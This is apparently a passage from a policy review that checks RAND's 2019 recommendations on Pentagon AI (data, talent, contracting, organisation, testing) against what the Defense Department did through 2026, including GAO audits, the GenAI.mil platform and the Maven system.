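Start-ups, by contrast, struggled to get a contract at all. Long, complicated procedures raise costs, which large contractors can absorb more easily than small companies. The department had set up special offices, such as the Defense Innovation Unit, to work with young firms, and it could use more flexible contracts for some prototypes. Early data from some of these offices were promising, but interviewees generally agreed that the department still had trouble working with start-ups. This evidence is second-hand, since the industry interviews included no start-ups.

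None of the eleven recommendations would directly change how the Pentagon contracts with small firms. None addresses the short research projects and inflexible funding that staff at the services' laboratories said discouraged new ideas. The closest is T-7, on releasing data, but it is hard to see how that would help a company that can't afford the paperwork.

### Data

The Pentagon's data problems begin with its failure to keep details that a learning algorithm may need. Many of its programs date from when storage was scarce, so they saved only what someone needed immediately, often as a total or average without the original records.

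Existing data were often hard to obtain. Some owners withheld them to keep influence or avoid scrutiny, while others feared a security breach at the recipient's end. Interviewees said that getting access could take most of a year and understanding the data another six months. The department ran tens of thousands of software applications, and few could exchange data easily. Leaders might hear two different figures for the same thing in consecutive briefings, and they learned to distrust both.

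Even accessible data could be useless without an explanation of what it meant. The team gives the example of an Army database that records how many tanks are at a facility. The number might cover only working tanks, all the tanks assigned to a particular unit, or every tank on the site, working or not. A person could call the facility and ask. An algorithm trained on thousands of such entries would mix up the meanings, with no indication that anything was wrong.

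Under S-3, the department should recognise data as critical resources, collect and prepare them more carefully, and share them more widely while protecting them. The diagnosis is convincing, particularly as Project Maven and the JAIC's repair-prediction project had both run into these problems, but the remedy is the vaguest of the four strategic recommendations. Industry interviewees knew of no shortcut and said engineers had to examine each data set, find the causes of its errors and fix them. Some government interviewees had a more concrete idea. They had noticed that financial data improved somewhat after Congress pressed the department to make its accounts fit for an audit, and they suggested similar long-term goals for other functions. The team recorded this idea in an appendix but did not make it a recommendation.

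Recommendation T-7 concerns the chief data officer, a post the department first filled in August 2018. In the report's summary, this official "should make" some data sets available to AI researchers, but in the full chapter the official "should consider" doing so. The data need not relate to critical missions. The proposal was meant to help recruitment as well as research, since academics and companies had told the team that interesting data attract talented people and lead to partnerships.

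### Talent

The Pentagon could not count its AI specialists because it had no job classification for them. Civilians with the right skills worked as operations researchers, programme analysts, scientists, software developers or engineers. The Army and Navy were considering a separate AI specialty for service members, but the Air Force and Marines were not. Some interviewees treated AI, software, data science and cyber security as more or less interchangeable. The department had also not agreed on whether to build AI itself, which requires researchers and programmers, or buy it, which requires managers who can judge a contractor's work.

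People with AI skills saw no clear career path, and interviewees believed that technical work limited an officer's chances of promotion. Private companies offered higher salaries and hired faster. Even so, AI workers in industry typically left their jobs after two to four years, and leading universities struggled to keep their professors.

The team concluded that the Pentagon should stop expecting people to stay for a whole career. Recommendation S-4 calls for "permeability", which would let people move easily between active duty, the reserves, civilian defence posts, companies and universities, with each move counting as useful experience. Universities already did something similar by offering half-time posts and long sabbaticals in industry. The team also wanted more openness. Many interviewees thought the defence mission would attract recruits, but the team pointed out that it is hard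 to be drawn to a mission if you can't talk about it or your part in it.

Officials in personnel policy were less convinced that change was needed. They thought the department already had enough flexibility in hiring and pay, including a new system for civilian cyber specialists and recent changes that made it easier to bring civilians in as officers. People in the research laboratories, who were competing for AI specialists, had a much clearer idea of the skills they needed. The two views are compatible, because managers may not use the flexibility the rules give them. The team doubted that the existing measures would have enough effect across the department.

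S-4 does not, however, deal with the missing job classification. The team's case study of cyber security may explain the omission, because creating job codes for cyber workers had taken years of negotiation between the Pentagon and other agencies. But without a way to identify its AI workers, the department would struggle to tell whether permeability was leading more of them to join than to leave.

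## What the Pentagon did next, 2020 to 2026

Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer and the JAIC director's boss, called RAND's report a "thorough and thoughtful critique", according to MeriTalk. He promised to weigh it along with recent reports by the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created. Arlo Abrahamson, a JAIC spokesperson, said the department had not been "standing still" while RAND worked, and that it and Congress had already reached some of the same conclusions.

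C4ISRNET went further than the report, writing that the Pentagon had no coherent strategy for using AI. The report had criticised the strategy for lacking baselines and metrics. Breaking Defense wrote that Congress was certain to consider strengthening the JAIC in its next defence bill. It also noted that the centre could only offer guidance to the military services, even after its director was designated the senior official for AI.

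### What Congress changed in 2021

Congress strengthened the JAIC through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021. *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021) amended Section 238, the provision behind the RAND study. The JAIC's director would report directly to the deputy secretary of defense instead of the chief information officer for two years, or longer if the deputy secretary chose. Congress also gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to issue regulations that would let the director find, obtain and reuse the services' data and models.

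In another section, *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, Congress let the director make purchases for the centre's own work. C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020) puts the limit at $75 million.

These changes match neither of the two options in S-1. Permission to spend $75 million is much less than control of the services' AI budgets. Congress required the Secretary to give AI roles to officials in each service, but it created no council for the JAIC's director to chair. However, a direct reporting line to the deputy secretary went beyond both options, in which RAND asked only for a yearly appearance before the deputy's advisory group.

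Two smaller provisions come closer to RAND's advice. Congress ordered the department to find at least five uses for existing AI in management work such as personnel, auditing and finance, the kind of AI RAND wanted the JAIC to start with. Congress also asked for regular reports on whether a posting to the JAIC harmed an officer's career.

The documents don't show that RAND's report led to these changes. The new AI provisions do not name the study, although they delete the subsection that had ordered it. The commission and the board had urged similar changes, and Abrahamson's remark suggests that some of the thinking predated the report. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, later traced the history of the Pentagon's AI offices in *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) without mentioning RAND. The report may well have given people on Capitol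 Hill useful arguments, but nobody has shown publicly that it changed any of the provisions.

### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

The JAIC had little time to use its new position. On 8 December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, ordered the creation of a successor office under a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO). The new office took over in 2022, reported to Hicks, and combined AI with data and digital services.

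RAND had expected the JAIC to last ten years or more. It lasted less than four, because Hicks wanted a bigger central office and not because its work was done. The Pentagon still had a central AI office in late 2026, so RAND's forecast has so far held for the function, though not for the organisation.

That office has since changed its name and moved down the Pentagon's hierarchy. On 14 August 2025 Steve Feinberg, Hicks's successor, placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, who had commissioned the RAND study as the JAIC's director, said the move signalled to the force that AI "isn't a priority", but the CDAO (2025) said in its announcement that the realignment would speed up the spread of AI. The 2021 law had guaranteed the old reporting line for only two years.

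Feinberg also gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy and three months to recommend changes to the office's charter, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The strategy came out on 9 January 2026, nearly three months late. It was issued under the name Department of War (2026), which the Trump administration uses for the Department of Defense, though only Congress can change the legal name. In the strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced seven "pace-setting projects", from drone swarms to office software, and told the CDAO to rank the department's other AI efforts by speed and impact. Feinberg and Michael would receive monthly progress reports.

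This complicates Shanahan's complaint, because the office had lost its direct line but its work now came before the deputy secretary every month. The monthly ranking also resembles the portfolio review in T-3, and Hegseth's order that each service chief and combatant commander name an AI lead to work with the CDAO resembles the second option. But one of the strategy's headings is "Competition > Centralized Planning", and the CDAO still did not control the services' money. Its new superior, Michael, did not control it either. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon's Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026) reports that government auditors warned in February 2026 that Michael had little guarantee that the services' research spending matched the department's priorities.

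The Pentagon introduced control of that kind for drones in 2026. In *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum of 29 June, Hegseth created a manager who reports to the deputy secretary and can direct changes to the services' budget requests for most unmanned systems. The manager can also give tasks to the services' staff and stop a system from entering use. The manager's responsibilities include autonomy, AI and swarming software, but not the largest existing weapons programmes.

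This is the closest the Pentagon has come to trying RAND's first option, though it gave the powers to someone other than the central AI office. The RAND team had thought such powers would probably need an act of Congress. Hegseth relied on existing law and repeatedly said the manager must stay within it, so the legal obstacle may have been lower than RAND believed. It is too early to know whether the services will comply when the manager wants to move their money.

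In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that existing programmes were to continue but that the office's website now listed only two leaders. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven, its best-known system.

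The department therefore carried out part of S-1 and later reversed some of that work. The confusion over roles that RAND's interviewees described in 2019 has also persisted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the department define who was responsible for what in AI. The department agreed, but in August 2026 its officials told GAO they were still working on the charter and accompanying directive and hoped to finish by April 2027.

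### Metrics and data

The Pentagon has made more progress on metrics, at least on paper. GAO examined nine of the department's AI strategies and plans and found that none fully described the resources needed. The department's inventory of AI projects left out classified work. GAO has since closed six of its seven recommendations, partly because a new strategy in 2023 set goals, and guidance in 2024 described how to choose and review performance measures. GAO closed the recommendation on metrics because the department had a process for measuring progress, which does not show how much progress it has made.

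The 2026 strategy is more specific about what to measure. Hegseth ordered measures of how quickly AI reaches users, how many use it and how it affects missions. The CDAO had 30 days to define the measures of speed, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. RAND wanted baselines so that the department could tell whether AI had improved anything, and only the measures of mission impact could show that. The department has published no results from the mission measures.

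The department dropped the common platform, the part of the JAIC's plans that RAND's interviewees liked best. By January 2023, it had merged the main parts of the platform, which the JAIC called the Joint Common Foundation, into Advana, a data-analysis system. In September 2025, it told GAO that it had stopped supporting the original platform and that people across the department had adopted alternatives. Even if they have, those alternatives may not amount to a common platform.

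The Pentagon also partly carried out S-3, on treating data as a critical resource. A departmental memorandum of May 2021 required the services to keep catalogues of their data. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered them to hand over those catalogues within 30 days. He also authorized the CDAO to direct the release of any data to cleared users with a valid purpose. An office that refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days.

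This rule is stronger than anything in the RAND report, though it suggests that the 2021 law and memorandum had not solved the problem. It addresses access much more than quality. An AI developer who gets RAND's Army tank database within a week still needs to know which tanks it counts. Neither GAO's audits nor the 2026 strategy shows whether the department released any sample data sets to outside researchers, as RAND had wanted (T-7).

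### Testing and buying

S-2 called for a joint effort with industry and universities to improve the testing of AI. It is unclear from public evidence whether this happened, but the Pentagon's attitude did change. In the 2026 strategy, Hegseth listed testing and certification, along with contracting and hiring, among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not written into law. The strategy states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI that does not reliably do what its users intend.

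There is a case for this, since a rule written for aircraft may needlessly delay a harmless office tool, and RAND also complained about slow procedures. But the team's worst doubts about testing concerned safety-critical systems, which waiving tests would not make safer. Hegseth also wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which would be very fast for the Pentagon but would leave little time to repeat the tests for each new model.

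In December 2025 GAO reported that the department's general testing policies also did not fully follow good practice, such as involving testers early and gathering users' feedback repeatedly, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). That audit covered weapons in general, so it is only weak evidence about AI. But RAND had also hoped to get testers involved early, by putting a testing budget in every AI project (T-5).

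For drones, the new manager oversees operational tests and also decides when a system is ready for mass production. Having both jobs lets the manager act quickly on a bad test result. But the manager is also under orders to deliver drones fast, and may be reluctant to find problems that would delay them.

The Pentagon has been slow to issue guidance on buying AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO found that the department had no general guidance, though the CDAO ran an online marketplace, Tradewind, to speed up purchases. By May 2025 the CDAO had drafted a decision aid, and the Army, Navy and Air Force had agreed to write their own guidance but were largely waiting for the department's. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), GAO added that the department did not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases because no policy required it to. The department agreed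 to change this. The workshop that RAND proposed in T-4 would have been an inexpensive way to share such lessons.

### Talent

Four years after RAND reported that the Pentagon could not count its AI specialists, GAO reached the same conclusion in its workforce audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). By then the department had described the work that AI specialists do, but it had not attached those descriptions to people and posts in its personnel systems. According to MeriTalk's report on the audit, the department only partly agreed with GAO and said the auditors had confused defining a workforce with identifying its members. GAO disagreed but loosened the wording of its recommendations.

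In August 2024, the department planned to finish the coding by September 2026 and the remaining steps by March 2027, and said it needed more money. As of September 2025, it had not sent GAO an update.

Bringing in outsiders seems to have gone better. Cameron Stanley, an Air Force veteran who runs the central AI office, came from the private sector with a team that included other industry recruits. The 2026 strategy required every part of the department to use its special hiring and pay powers and to submit an AI hiring plan within 60 days. Sonu Shankar, a cybersecurity specialist, joined as an adviser through a programme called BOND and became the department's second-ranking information officer in August 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Sonu Shankar appointed as Pentagon principal deputy CIO*).

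These senior appointments are examples of the "permeability" that RAND recommended in S-4, so that recommendation can be called partly carried out. But RAND was equally concerned with programmers who might spend three years in the Air Force, leave for a company and later come back. Without a count of AI workers, nobody can say whether such people are becoming more common.

### How the forecast fared

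RAND expected enterprise AI to reach the whole department by about the end of 2024 if the Pentagon invested enough. Enterprise AI had not spread that far by January 2025, when the second Trump administration took office. Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* that James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI at that time. That is less than 3 percent of a workforce of about three million.

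AI use then spread very fast. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial chatbots. Google's Gemini was available first, and ChatGPT and Grok followed at the end of August 2026. Mazol said that by September 1.7 million people had used the platform and about half a million used it almost every day. The exact number is uncertain. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total, though the two reports appeared within about a day of each other. The officials must have been counting different things.

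RAND's five-year forecast was too optimistic about access by a year or two, a small error for a forecast about AI. But the team had in mind a different kind of management system from a chatbot open to everyone. A clerk can use a chatbot to draft an email without changing how the department pays its bills.

The benefits are also much less certain than the access. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) relays one of the officials' favourite examples, using a chatbot to help write reports to Congress. This may have saved staff a week on a report, or introduced errors that took someone else a week to deal with. The department has not published a comparison with the speed or quality of earlier reports.

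RAND's window for mission-support AI runs from about 2025 to 2029. Project Maven has grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform Palantir built for intelligence analysis and command. More than 100,000 people used it by September 2026, according to the headline of another report by Harper. Leaders have ordered the department to make it a formal programme with its own place in the budget. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the system now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting.

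That fits the forecast, though one successful platform is not "most" mission-support AI, and the number of users doesn't show how many rely on its AI features. Maven is also hard to place in RAND's categories, because the same software now helps with budgets, which RAND would have called enterprise AI, and with battlefield command, which is close to operational AI.

RAND expected most operational AI to arrive after 2029, so it is too early to judge that forecast. In his June 2026 memorandum Hegseth wrote that the United States had been "slow to field" unmanned systems at scale, while its adversaries together made millions a year. He did not say how many American systems were in use, and even a large number would not show that RAND was wrong, because many drones have a human pilot and little AI. The department is trying to field operational AI sooner than RAND expected. One of its pace-setting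 projects aims to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*, reports that the head of the Defense Innovation Unit took leave in October 2026 to help with a push for an autonomous warfare command.

### Which technical limits remain

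RAND's description of AI models as "artisanal", each built for one task, is now the most outdated part of its 2019 report. A general-purpose language model can summarise a regulation, translate a letter and write a computer program without a new set of labelled examples for each task. Mazol contrasted the commercial models on GenAI.mil with the department's earlier "homebrew, bespoke" ones. By April 2026 the workforce had used the platform to create 100,000 agents, and most of the people who made them were presumably not machine-learning engineers.

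Computing power has become a problem in a way that RAND did not foresee. RAND said that using a network takes much less computing than training it. That is still true of a single question to a chatbot, but hundreds of thousands of people now ask questions every day. In September 2026 Stanley said that the department did not have the computing capacity, and wanted smaller models, matched to their tasks, that would cost less to run.

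The limits that matter most in combat are harder for outsiders to check. GenAI.mil's popularity does not show whether a model will work when an enemy tampers with its inputs or when a unit loses its connection to the cloud. A soldier can ignore a bad paragraph from a chatbot, but there may be no time for anyone to notice that a drone has misread its target.
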